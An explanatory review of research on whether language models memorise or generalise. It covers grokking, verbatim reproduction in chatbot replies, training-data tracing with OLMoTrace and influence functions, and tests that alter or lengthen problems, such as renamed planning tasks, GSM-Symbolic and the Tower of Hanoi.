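1. Place the 113 numbers at equal distances around a circle. The number 100 is then at an angle of about 318.6 degrees, and 50 is at about 159.3 degrees.
2. Find the sine and cosine of both angles, A and B.
3. Combine them using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and the corresponding one for the sine. The result is the position of the angle A + B.
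4. Read off the number at that position. Here the angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is the same position as 117.9 degrees, where the number 37 is.

The procedure needs no separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same position. It needs a sine and a cosine for each of the 113 numbers, and these 226 stored values are enough for all 12,769 sums. Like Levesque's pamphlet on addition, it combines a small table with a method for using it.

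Song and Ye cite an explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues for why a network would replace a table that already gives perfect answers on its training problems. Varma and colleagues propose that a memorising solution and a general solution compete within the network. The network learns the memorising solution faster, but that solution needs larger parameters to produce equally confident answers. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step and therefore favours the general solution.

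### A race between storing and generalising

Song and Ye tested whether a model's capacity determines when grokking occurs. They trained transformers of many sizes, mostly on modular division, using half of each table as training data. The full table for 113 has 12,656 entries, which excludes division by zero. They estimated that a model can store 0.785 bits per parameter, so it would need about 55,000 parameters to store the training half of that table.

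Some models slightly too small to store the table solved nearly all the training and test problems, so they must have found something more compact. Many models with enough room for the table also learned the rule immediately. Grokking, in which a model stores the table before learning the rule, began only in still larger models.

To explain this, Song and Ye timed storage and rule learning separately. For storage, they gave each model the same number of problems with random answers and counted how many passes through the data it needed to memorise them. For rule learning, they counted the passes a model needed to get 99 per cent of unseen division problems right. Small models learned the rule faster than they stored examples. Larger models did both faster, but storage sped up more and eventually overtook rule learning. Models above the size where this happens tend to store the training examples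 first and learn the rule later, a pattern called grokking.

Across ten prime numbers, the model size at the crossover and the size at which grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. Grokking typically began in models about 32 per cent smaller than predicted, so the crossover is only an approximate guide. When Song and Ye extended their fitted curves to larger primes, the curves implied that no model of any size would grok in all ten repeats of the experiment for primes above about 168. They still found five cases where this happened just above that number, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

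These models were small and were trained on a single family of tasks, each with an exact, compact rule. The experiments show that a model with enough capacity to store its training examples may still learn a rule first, if learning the rule is quicker than storing the examples. They don't show how often ordinary text contains rules that a network can learn so quickly.

### Cases that no rule covers

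A network that has learned to divide no longer needs the table of answers, but much of what people ask a language model doesn't follow from any rule. The birthplace of an obscure poet may appear in a single document, and a model that hasn't stored it can only guess. Suppose a fifth of questions are about such facts. A model that stored none of them would get at most about four fifths of the questions right, apart from lucky guesses, however well it had learned everything else.

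In 2020, Vitaly Feldman proposed that networks memorise to fit the long tail of their data, the many kinds of case that are each rare. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a leading explanation of why memorisation occurs. On this view, memorising rare cases is necessary for good accuracy and isn't a fault that better training would remove.

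Some of Morris and colleagues' results fit this idea. They trained a model with 20 million parameters on more English web text than it could store, and looked at which passages it had memorised most. These were usually the ones with the rarest words, often stray passages of Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. General patterns help little in predicting passages so unlike the rest of the corpus, so the model can predict them well only by storing them. These results don't show that storing such passages improves accuracy on anything else.

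In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn a language without memorising any of its training examples. They repeatedly trained existing models on strings from artificial languages with known grammars. They counted a string as memorised only when the model predicted it better than it ever could have by learning from the other strings alone. By the time the models performed best on new strings, they had memorised nearly all the training strings in one language and a sizeable share in another whose strings were more predictable.

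This shows that memorisation accompanied the best learning, but not that it contributed to it. Ghosh and colleagues also tried a training method that temporarily leaves out strings the model already predicts well. It reduced memorisation, and average performance on new strings stayed the same or improved, so at least some of the memorisation was unnecessary. This result does not refute Feldman's argument, because the grammar produced every string in these languages and there were no isolated facts to remember.

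In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) varied how strongly the training loss pushed a model to memorise. They added 50 questions with answers from each of five standard tests to the training data and held out the rest. More pressure improved the models' accuracy on the added questions and left it about the same on the others, so extra memorisation neither helped nor harmed generalisation in this small experiment. We can infer little about rare facts from this, since the models had no reason to need the memorised answers for the other questions.

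### Both kinds of learning in pretraining

Eichin and colleagues found no early phase of storing text followed by a later phase of learning general patterns in the pretraining of the Pythia models, although grokking and the experiments with small datasets might suggest that order. They followed 128 passages through each model's training. The finished model could recite half of them, and the other half were a comparison group that it couldn't recite. They also tracked the models' scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one.

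In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, loss on memorised passages began to differ from loss on the comparison group within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of the tokens in the memorised passages. Its scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, levelled off at around the same time. Memorisation and basic grammar thus developed together, although BLiMP doesn't test harder kinds of generalisation, such as reasoning.

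The difference from Morris and colleagues' experiments may come from the supply of text. Their models trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset, while a model in pretraining continually receives new passages. Each Pythia training step uses about 2 million tokens, or nearly 8 million bits at Shannon's rate. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store the text from only about the first 500 steps. Pretraining therefore leaves little time when the model could store everything it has seen.

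Eichin and colleagues also studied why some passages need many copies while others don't. Every training step changes the parameters, and these changes can undo what the model learned from an earlier passage. This happened throughout training to passages with more than five copies in the corpus, so the model needed to see them again to keep them. The rarer passages that the model memorised were mostly unaffected by training on other text, which may explain how a model can remember something it has seen only a few times. But the researchers estimated these effects from simulated training steps at saved stages of the model, and they counted only exact duplicates as copies.

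Models can also learn a general method for memorising data that has no pattern. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100,000 strings of 100 random zeros and ones, then replaced them all with new random strings. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, but the models learned the new strings much faster than they had learned the old ones. The largest single-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after seeing them once. Its attention heads had learned to pass on information identifying the current string, and the network's other main component, the feed-forward layers, stored what came next.

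## Tracing ordinary replies back to the training text

To find out how much models copy in normal use, when nobody is trying to extract a book, researchers have searched the training data or the web for text that models wrote freely.

### Counting new runs of words

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, compared the output of four models with their training text. Three had trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-2, on 7.7 billion words of web text. The researchers gave each model 1,000 prompts and had it generate roughly 1,000 words after each. They then counted the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that occurred neither in the training data nor earlier in the same text. For comparison, they made the same count for the human text that originally followed each prompt.

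In every model, most runs of five or more words were new. Shorter runs were less often new than in human writing. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2 to 3 per cent of two-word runs and 17 to 22 per cent of three-word runs were new, compared with 6 and 31 per cent in human text. Beyond six words, the models' text had more new runs than the human text. But GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words. Long copied passages tended to come from text that appears repeatedly in the training data. Wikipedia has many near-identical articles about the Boat Race, a yearly rowing competition, and all three Wikipedia models produced the same 100-word passage from them, which occurs 56 times in the training data.

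Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the count for the Pythia models, whose corpus has 334 billion tokens. A quarter of the documents held back from the corpus for testing, the usual human baseline, shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training data, which suggests that many were duplicates or near-duplicates of training documents. The researchers therefore used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the corpus was collected as the baseline. The table compares these with text from the largest Pythia model.

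| Length of run, in tokens | New in the model's text | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% |

On these figures the model copies more than people do at longer lengths and less at short ones, the reverse of the 2021 result. (One figure caption in the paper gives the direction the other way round, but the abstract, the reported numbers and the conclusion all agree with the table.)

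Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference. Two differences in method also matter. The human text in the 2021 study came from the same collections as the training data, so it may have contained duplicates too, which would make the human text look less original. Pythia's text also had more new runs at every length when compared with the held-back documents. The 2021 study also limited models to the 40 most probable words at each step, while the Pythia figures come from unrestricted sampling. When Merrill and colleagues restricted the choice in similar ways, Pythia's text had fewer new runs than the human text at short lengths as well. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71 per cent of its ten-token runs were new.

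Larger models also copied more. At each token, the researchers measured the longest sequence of tokens ending there that also occurs in the corpus. These sequences averaged 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model, 6.2 for the largest and 4.7 for text written by people.

### A new sentence from two old ones

It takes very little to write a sentence that nobody has written before. Suppose that a corpus consists of two sentences:

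- The doctor said that the patient needed a long rest.
- The mayor said that the bridge needed a new coat of paint.

A simple program starts with the first two words of either sentence. It then repeatedly finds the last two words it has written somewhere in the corpus and adds the word that follows them there, so every three-word run in its output comes from the corpus. The output can vary at the opening, after "that the", and after "needed a", which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sentences. Six of them are new, including "The doctor said that the bridge needed a long rest."

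| Length of run, in words | Runs in the sentence | New runs | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Language models show the same broad pattern of familiar short runs and new long ones, so the pattern alone can't show that a model does anything more than this program. A new sentence that makes sense can't show it either, because the program can also produce one. "The mayor said that the patient needed a long rest" is another of the six. With a longer corpus the program would produce far more nonsense, because it ignores everything before the last two words, but the count of new runs includes nonsense too. Merrill and colleagues point out that "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" would count as a new run of four.

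McCoy and colleagues also found that 74 per cent of the sentences from one of the Wikipedia models had an overall grammatical structure that no training sentence had. A chaining program can create new structures too, by joining the start of one sentence to the end of another. When the researchers checked GPT-2's new text by hand, they found that it was usually grammatical, though it fairly often contradicted itself. GPT-2 also coined words such as "IKEA-ness" by adding familiar endings, which a program that chains whole words could not do.

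Later studies therefore measure quality together with novelty. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, a 2025 paper on the OLMo and Pythia models, combines the two in a harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality ÷ (originality + quality)

Originality here depends on which of a text's n-grams are missing from the model's training data. A text that scores 1 for originality but 0.1 for quality gets 0.18 under the formula, so nonsense no longer scores well.

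In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers judging expressions in human and AI text. Expressions with more new n-grams were somewhat more likely to strike the experts as creative, but about 91 per cent of those in the top quarter for new n-grams still did not. In text from open models, but not in human writing, newer wording also tended to fit its context less well.

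### Everyday replies from chatbots

The models in these counts mostly continued text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, tested that year's commercial chatbots on common requests, including tutorials, stories, letters and film reviews. They used 3,696 prompts. Because the training data was unpublished, they searched 10 terabytes of web text instead. They measured the share of each reply made up of strings of at least 50 characters, or roughly eight to ten words, that appeared word for word in the web text, excluding any overlap with the prompt.

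The average share ranged from about 7 per cent for Google's Gemini models to just over 15 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. About 73,000 conversations between real users and earlier chatbots gave similar results. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles had the most, at 27 per cent on average. About 2.5 per cent of replies contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. One reply from Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

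The researchers compared the chatbots with people who had written stories, explanations and film reviews online after the models' training data ended. The median overlap for people was zero in all three kinds of writing. The human average for film reviews was over 7 per cent, mainly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped almost entirely with the web, 122 were copies of older reviews.

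Some of the matches were stock phrases that anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were much rarer, such as "They had to be very careful not to let the German", which came from one of Claude's replies and appears on only a handful of web pages. To roughly separate memory from common phrasing, the researchers asked for news articles about real events, some from before the end of a model's training data and some from after it. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Since the newspaper style was the same for both, much of the difference probably came from memorised reports.

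The overlap figures leave out paraphrases and any copying from training material newer than March 2022, when the web text ended. Much of the copying seems to have been unnecessary, since the average overlap fell from around 16 per cent to around 6 per cent when the researchers instructed Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text.

### Searching the complete training data

With an open model, researchers can search the training corpus itself instead of using the web as a substitute. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built for the OLMo models, searches all 3.2 billion of the models' training documents and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply.

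The tool is this fast because the researchers sorted the corpus in advance, listing every position in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match starting at each word of a reply, the tool looks up where the text from that word onward would go in the list and checks the entries on either side. It then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. These are the long or unusual matches, which are the least likely to be coincidences.

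In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. One step was calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210, and OLMoTrace found that step word for word in the post-training data. The model may have recalled the line, or worked it out and written it in the standard notation, which would produce the same text. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the reply.

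*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, makes the stronger claim that the tool identifies memorised content. Its example is a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, which the tool splits into matches such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The model must have learned the date from its training data, because no rule predicts it. But the match doesn't show which document the model learned it from, since any biography would use much the same words.

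Exact search can also miss a real copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 study of computer code, tested OLMoTrace on programs whose variables had been renamed. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many other programs. A search that tolerates such changes finds more copies, but it will also find more text that is similar by chance.

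### From matching words to measuring influence

A training document can affect a model's reply without resembling it, and a text search cannot find such a document even if it allows inexact matches. To find these documents, researchers estimate influence, which is how much the probability of a reply would change if a particular document had been missing from the training data. The counterfactual test of memorisation uses the same idea, but measures the change in the probability of the document itself.

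Retraining a model once for each of several million documents is impossible, so an influence function estimates the result from the finished model.

1. For each parameter, it calculates how much a slight increase would raise or lower the log-probability of the reply. This is the reply's slope for that parameter.
2. It does the same for the document.
3. It multiplies the two slopes and divides by the curvature, which reflects how firmly the rest of the training data holds that parameter in place.
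4. It adds up the results for all the parameters.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with curvatures of 1 and 10, and the reply's slopes are 2 and 1. Document A has slopes of 1 and 0, so its influence is 2 × 1 ÷ 1 = 2. Document B has slopes of 0 and 3, so its influence is 1 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Without dividing by curvature, B would rank first, with 3 to A's 2. The division ranks A first because removing B would hardly change the second parameter, which many other documents also constrain. A negative influence means the document made the reply less likely.

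This version treats the parameters as independent. In a real network they interact, so the full calculation needs a curvature for every pair of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many to store, so every practical method relies on approximations.

### Documents with answers and documents with methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare factual questions with simple mathematics. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they took 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, linear equations, and the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5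 million 512-token pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

For 55 per cent of the factual questions put to the smaller model, at least one of the 500 most influential documents stated the answer. For the reasoning questions, the figure was only 7.4 per cent. The larger model's figures were 30 per cent and zero. Its factual questions were more obscure, which may explain the lower factual figure. The researchers also searched part of the sample and found documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. These documents ranked below the top 500, so the low reasoning figures weren't simply due to answers missing from the sample.

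The documents that did rank highly for the slope questions often explained how to find a slope. For a line through the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the formula is

slope = (y₂ − y₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁).

A line through (1, 2) and (4, 11) therefore has a slope of 9 ÷ 3 = 3. Documents that gave this method as an equation or computer code were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such connection. To check whether similar wording explained this, the researchers wrote control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. The connection mostly disappeared for these questions. Some of the connection did seem to come from how documents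 laid out their steps.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying methods learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers. Most of the evidence fits this well, but one result fits less well. If reasoning draws on a broader range of documents, their influence should be spread more evenly over the ranking than it is for factual questions. In the larger model, it was slightly more concentrated at the top. The researchers think this may be noise, or may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to remember it.

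Their calculation also covers only a sample of the pretraining data, because ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model. It includes only the feed-forward layers and treats attention as fixed. It ignores fine-tuning, although fine-tuned models wrote the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the models could have been retrieving answers from rare documents outside the sample, but they think this unlikely because small sums are common and the answers that were in the sample had little influence. The mathematics was also very easy, as they chose only tasks on which a model was right at least 80 per cent of the time.

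### How far to trust the estimates

The conclusion depends on whether influence functions identify the right documents. Ruis and colleagues partly checked this by removing documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining the model. Accuracy fell significantly more when they removed the documents the method ranked highest than when they removed the same number at random.

Li, Zhao and colleagues got much worse results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on about 250 examples, 20 of which contained harmful instructions, and the models began to give harmful replies. The harmful examples were the obvious cause, but the influence methods ranked one of them first in at most 21 per cent of cases, while a simple comparison of the models' internal representations did so in at least 96 per cent. On a task of matching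 arithmetic problems of the same type, the influence methods were right at least 94 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues used approximations that need less computation than those Ruis and colleagues used, and studied only fine-tuning, so their results don't refute the study of Command R, but they do show that a method can work on one kind of task and fail on another.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the method on pretraining. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, deleted the sentences that expressed a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and trained new models on the rest. If only the original model learned the fact or pattern, the deleted sentences should be the influential ones.

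On average they were, but the results for individual facts were poor. In the models trained on Wikipedia, only 19 per cent of the ten most influential sentences for a typical fact mentioned both of the things it connects, such as Paris and France in the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Another 66 per cent mentioned just one. For grammar, sentences without the exact pattern were often still loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which keyword search was better than influence functions at finding text that states a given fact.

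This weakens the factual results more than the mathematical ones. A document may have taught the model a fact and still rank low, or merely mention the right name and rank high. Deleting sentences was also an imperfect test. It lowered accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covers by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent, so the models could often reach the right answer without the sentences that connected the two parts of the fact. The results for slopes are less open to this objection, because the influential documents contained a relevant formula and the same ones recurred across questions. Even so, nobody has removed those documents and retrained Command R to check.

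*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can learn a method from text that contains no answers. Its models trained on abstract sequences produced by simple algorithms before any ordinary text. According to the conference abstract, training on sequences made up only of correctly nested brackets raised accuracy at finding an item hidden in a long text from 10 to 98 per cent. In larger models, abstract sequences also improved later learning from language, code and mathematics. Brackets hold no facts about the hidden items, so whatever the models gained from them was a general skill. The experiment doesn't show that explanations of slopes in web pages work in the same way.

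## Altered problems and unsolved problems as tests

The developers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for the source of a reply. Instead, some researchers alter a familiar problem so that a remembered answer would be wrong. Others look at problems that nobody had solved, because no corpus could contain the answers. Both kinds of evidence bear on whether models that appear to reason are in fact retrieving.

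### Three accounts of how models solve problems

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued that language models perform "approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns records exactly as stored, a language model reconstructs a continuation word by word from probabilities, mixing material from different texts, so it isn't guaranteed to reproduce any of them exactly. Kambhampati thinks this mixing explains both the models' apparent creativity and their invented facts. He accepts that spotting patterns in problems is valuable, but he doesn't count a good guess as reasoning unless the system can also establish that the guess is correct.

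Kambhampati wrote that essay before the first reasoning models appeared. In 2026 he extended the view to them in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* He placed approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this account, the intermediate steps a model writes are like the words people mumble to jog their memory. They change the text the model continues and so make a useful continuation more likely, whether or not they make sense as an argument. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

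The AI researcher François Chollet put a similar view more bluntly in February 2024, writing that language models "work via memorization and interpolation" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). He called them a big curve fitted to a very large dataset, useful for automating a known task that matches the training data but not for adapting to anything new. He seems to mean interpolation in the sense of answering from similar cases. If so, a model should do worse as problems get further from its training data.

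In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) take a middle position that they call context-directed extrapolation. Training gives a model many tendencies, or "priors", and the prompt determines which ones the model uses. They describe two results that could not come from repeating stored text. In the first, a Llama 3 model completed the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" with 12. Ordinary addition gives 11, so the model had to infer from the two examples that it should add an extra 1. In the second, models saw one definition of an invented idiom, "winking at pringles", and then interpreted new uses of it correctly.

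Bonial and her co-authors argue that this ability falls short of what they call applying knowledge. A student who has learned what a verb is can pick out familiar verbs, while a linguist can work out which words are verbs in an unfamiliar language without being told what to look for. They think language models resemble the student. They say their account would be shown to be incomplete if a model kept performing at the linguist's level on a test that ruled out any help from its training.

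### What a fall in the score shows

Researchers who alter problems usually reason as follows.

1. The original problem, or something close to it, was in the training data.
2. The altered problem was not.
3. The same rule solves both, and it is no harder to apply in the altered version.
4. A model that applied the rule would therefore do equally well on both, while a model that recalled answers would do worse on the altered one.
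5. The size of the fall thus measures how much the model relied on recall.

Arithmetic in base 9 illustrates the method. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 27 + 58, the 7 and 8 make fifteen, which is one nine and six, so the last digit is 6 and 1 is carried. Adding that 1 to the 2 and 5 gives 8, so the answer is 86. A model that recalled the base-10 sum would give 85. Wu and colleagues set language models tasks of this kind in 2023. As Bonial and colleagues report, the models did better than chance but clearly worse than on the usual versions, and Wu's team concluded that the models' skills were tied to the usual conditions.

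The third premise is the weak one. Few texts contain sums in base 9, so a model has had little practice at them. People used to base 10 also make mistakes in base 9, and not because they memorised the answers to ordinary sums. A fall in accuracy may therefore mean that a model learned a rule too narrowly rather than that it stored answers. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two explanations for why code-writing models do worse after small changes to a problem.

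A steady score is also ambiguous, because a system that matched problems by meaning would pass any test that changed only the wording. Once published, altered problems can also enter the training data of later models.

### Planning with the names removed

Kambhampati's own test used planning problems, in which a program has to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A delivery problem might begin with a package and a truck in Paris, and the plan would be to load the package, drive to London and unload it. The problem statement defines every action and the conditions it requires, so changing "drive" to "xqt" and "Paris" to "b7" leaves the plan the same except for the names. Ordinary planning software does equally well on both versions, but a system that retrieves text about trucks can no longer use the familiar words to find it.

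GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent of a set of block-stacking problems. Its performance collapsed when Kambhampati's group changed the names in the problems, which Kambhampati took as evidence of approximate retrieval.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder version of this test on newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in an earlier standard test. The models had no access to tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings. A revised version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026. The last row gives the result for Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a section of the 2023 International Planning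 Competition.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The reasoning Kambhampati applied to GPT-4 implies that Gemini 3.1 Pro relies far less than GPT-4 on retrieval prompted by familiar names. Such names still help it somewhat, and it wrote considerably more intermediate text without them.

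A model may recognise a problem by its structure even when the names in it are random. Corrêa and colleagues read the intermediate steps of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it regularly identified four of the eight problem types despite the new names, including Sokoban, a well-known puzzle about pushing boxes. If recognition explained its success, random names should have lowered its score much more on the four types it never identified. Its score fell from 141 solved problems to 134 on those types, a loss of 5 per cent, and from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised, a loss of 7 per cent. Differences of a few problems may be chance, since on one type the model solved more with random names than with ordinary ones, but these figures don't suggest that recognition made up for the loss of the ordinary names.

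This comes close to the result that Bonial and her co-authors said would show their account to be incomplete. In a revision dated October 2026, they say the evidence they examined doesn't meet that condition. They could answer that random names remove only one source of help, since the problems are still written in a standard planning language that appears in many research papers. Researchers have also published renamed planning problems since 2023, and a developer may have trained a model on similar ones. But the 360 problems were new, so a model that learned to plan from such training would still have learned a method.

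Misleading names do more harm than random ones. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a program that searches for the replacement names that most damage a model's planning. These names cut planning success by 70 per cent in tests that included DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, and names chosen this way also worked on other models. A model that treated names purely as labels would be unaffected. But people are also slower to say that a word is printed in green ink if the word is "red", even though they can recognise green.

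### New numbers in school mathematics

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, applies the same idea to word problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. For example, a question about Sophie, who has 12 pencils and buys 5 packs of 8, might become one about Omar, who has 31 pencils and buys 14 packs of 26. The researchers made 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. Scores were consistently lower on the new versions, and the researchers suggested that this reflected limits in the models' logical reasoning.

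Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. One reason is that each set has only 100 questions, so a model with an 80 per cent chance of answering each one correctly will often score 76 or 84. Another is that the 50 versions of a question aren't independent, since a model that does poorly on the original will probably do poorly on most of the others. The new analysis allows for this by estimating a separate difficulty for each question.

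The altered questions also turned out to have larger numbers than the originals, which breaks the third premise. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

γ = log n₁ + log n₂ + …

The logarithm grows by 1 for each extra digit, so γ roughly tracks how many digits a model has to handle. In the pencil example, γ rises from 2.7 for Sophie to 4.1 for Omar. Anyone working by hand would make more mistakes with 14 × 26 than with 5 × 8. Once the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

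The researchers also tested the eight models with other prompts. The original prompt contained eight solved problems as a guide. They reworded these solutions, laid them out under headings, or replaced them with short computer programs so that ordinary software would do the arithmetic. For five of the models, the difference in performance between old and new questions was no longer statistically significant with any of the alternative prompts. If the models had memorised the answers to the old questions, rewording eight unrelated examples would be unlikely to remove their advantage on those questions.

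With 100 original questions, the study could easily have missed small effects, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. The study also left out a harder part of GSM-Symbolic, which added irrelevant statements to the questions. All 20 models are fairly old, so the results provide little evidence about the models of 2026.

### Longer versions of the same puzzle

In 2025 a team at Apple made problems longer instead of changing their surface details. Its paper, "The Illusion of Thinking", reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely on puzzles that were still quite simple. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

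The rule for solving it is short. The solver moves the top N − 1 of the N disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves (*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, 2026).

A collapse on tall stacks doesn't show that a model lacks the rule, because it could apply the rule and still occasionally slip. The table gives such a model's chance of completing the whole solution without a mistake, assuming the same small chance of error at every move.

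| Disks | Moves | If 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The model in the third column seems fully able to solve the puzzle with five disks and completely unable to solve it with ten. A conventional program would make no errors, so the failure at ten disks does show that a model is an unreliable way to carry out a long procedure. Tal Linzen, whose laboratory at New York University obtained results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that reliability matters whether or not people call the process reasoning.

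Another possible explanation is that long answers run into a limit on how much a model may write. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a follow-up with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models in which no answer was cut off, so the limit can't explain any mistakes in that experiment.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. His company sells such models, and his remark that it would be interesting to revisit the results suggests that he had no published rerun in mind. The planning study gives some independent evidence that newer models can sustain long sequences. GPT-5 produced one valid plan with 1,729 steps, more than a ten-disk tower requires, though for a different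 and perhaps more forgiving type of problem. Kambhampati accepts that newer models have extended the "inference horizon", his term for the length of procedure they can follow. He attributes this mostly to more training examples and better rewards, and thinks the models usually haven't learned the underlying algorithm.

### Test questions in the training data

Altered problems matter partly because researchers cannot be sure that the original questions were new to the model. Many standard tests have been on the web for years, often with their answers. A model that has memorised the answers can look more capable than it is, as Zhang and Emami's experiment with planted questions showed.

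Finding a question online doesn't show that a model memorised it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8 per cent of them, the search results contained both the correct answer and much of the question's wording. They also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe people and things instead of naming them. The average score of six models fell from 61.5 to 54.5 per cent.

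There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The model has to work out what an indirect description refers to, which adds a step. The largest falls, in law and ethics, amount to about three questions per model in each subject. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 per cent on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in how the researchers ran the model or read its answers.

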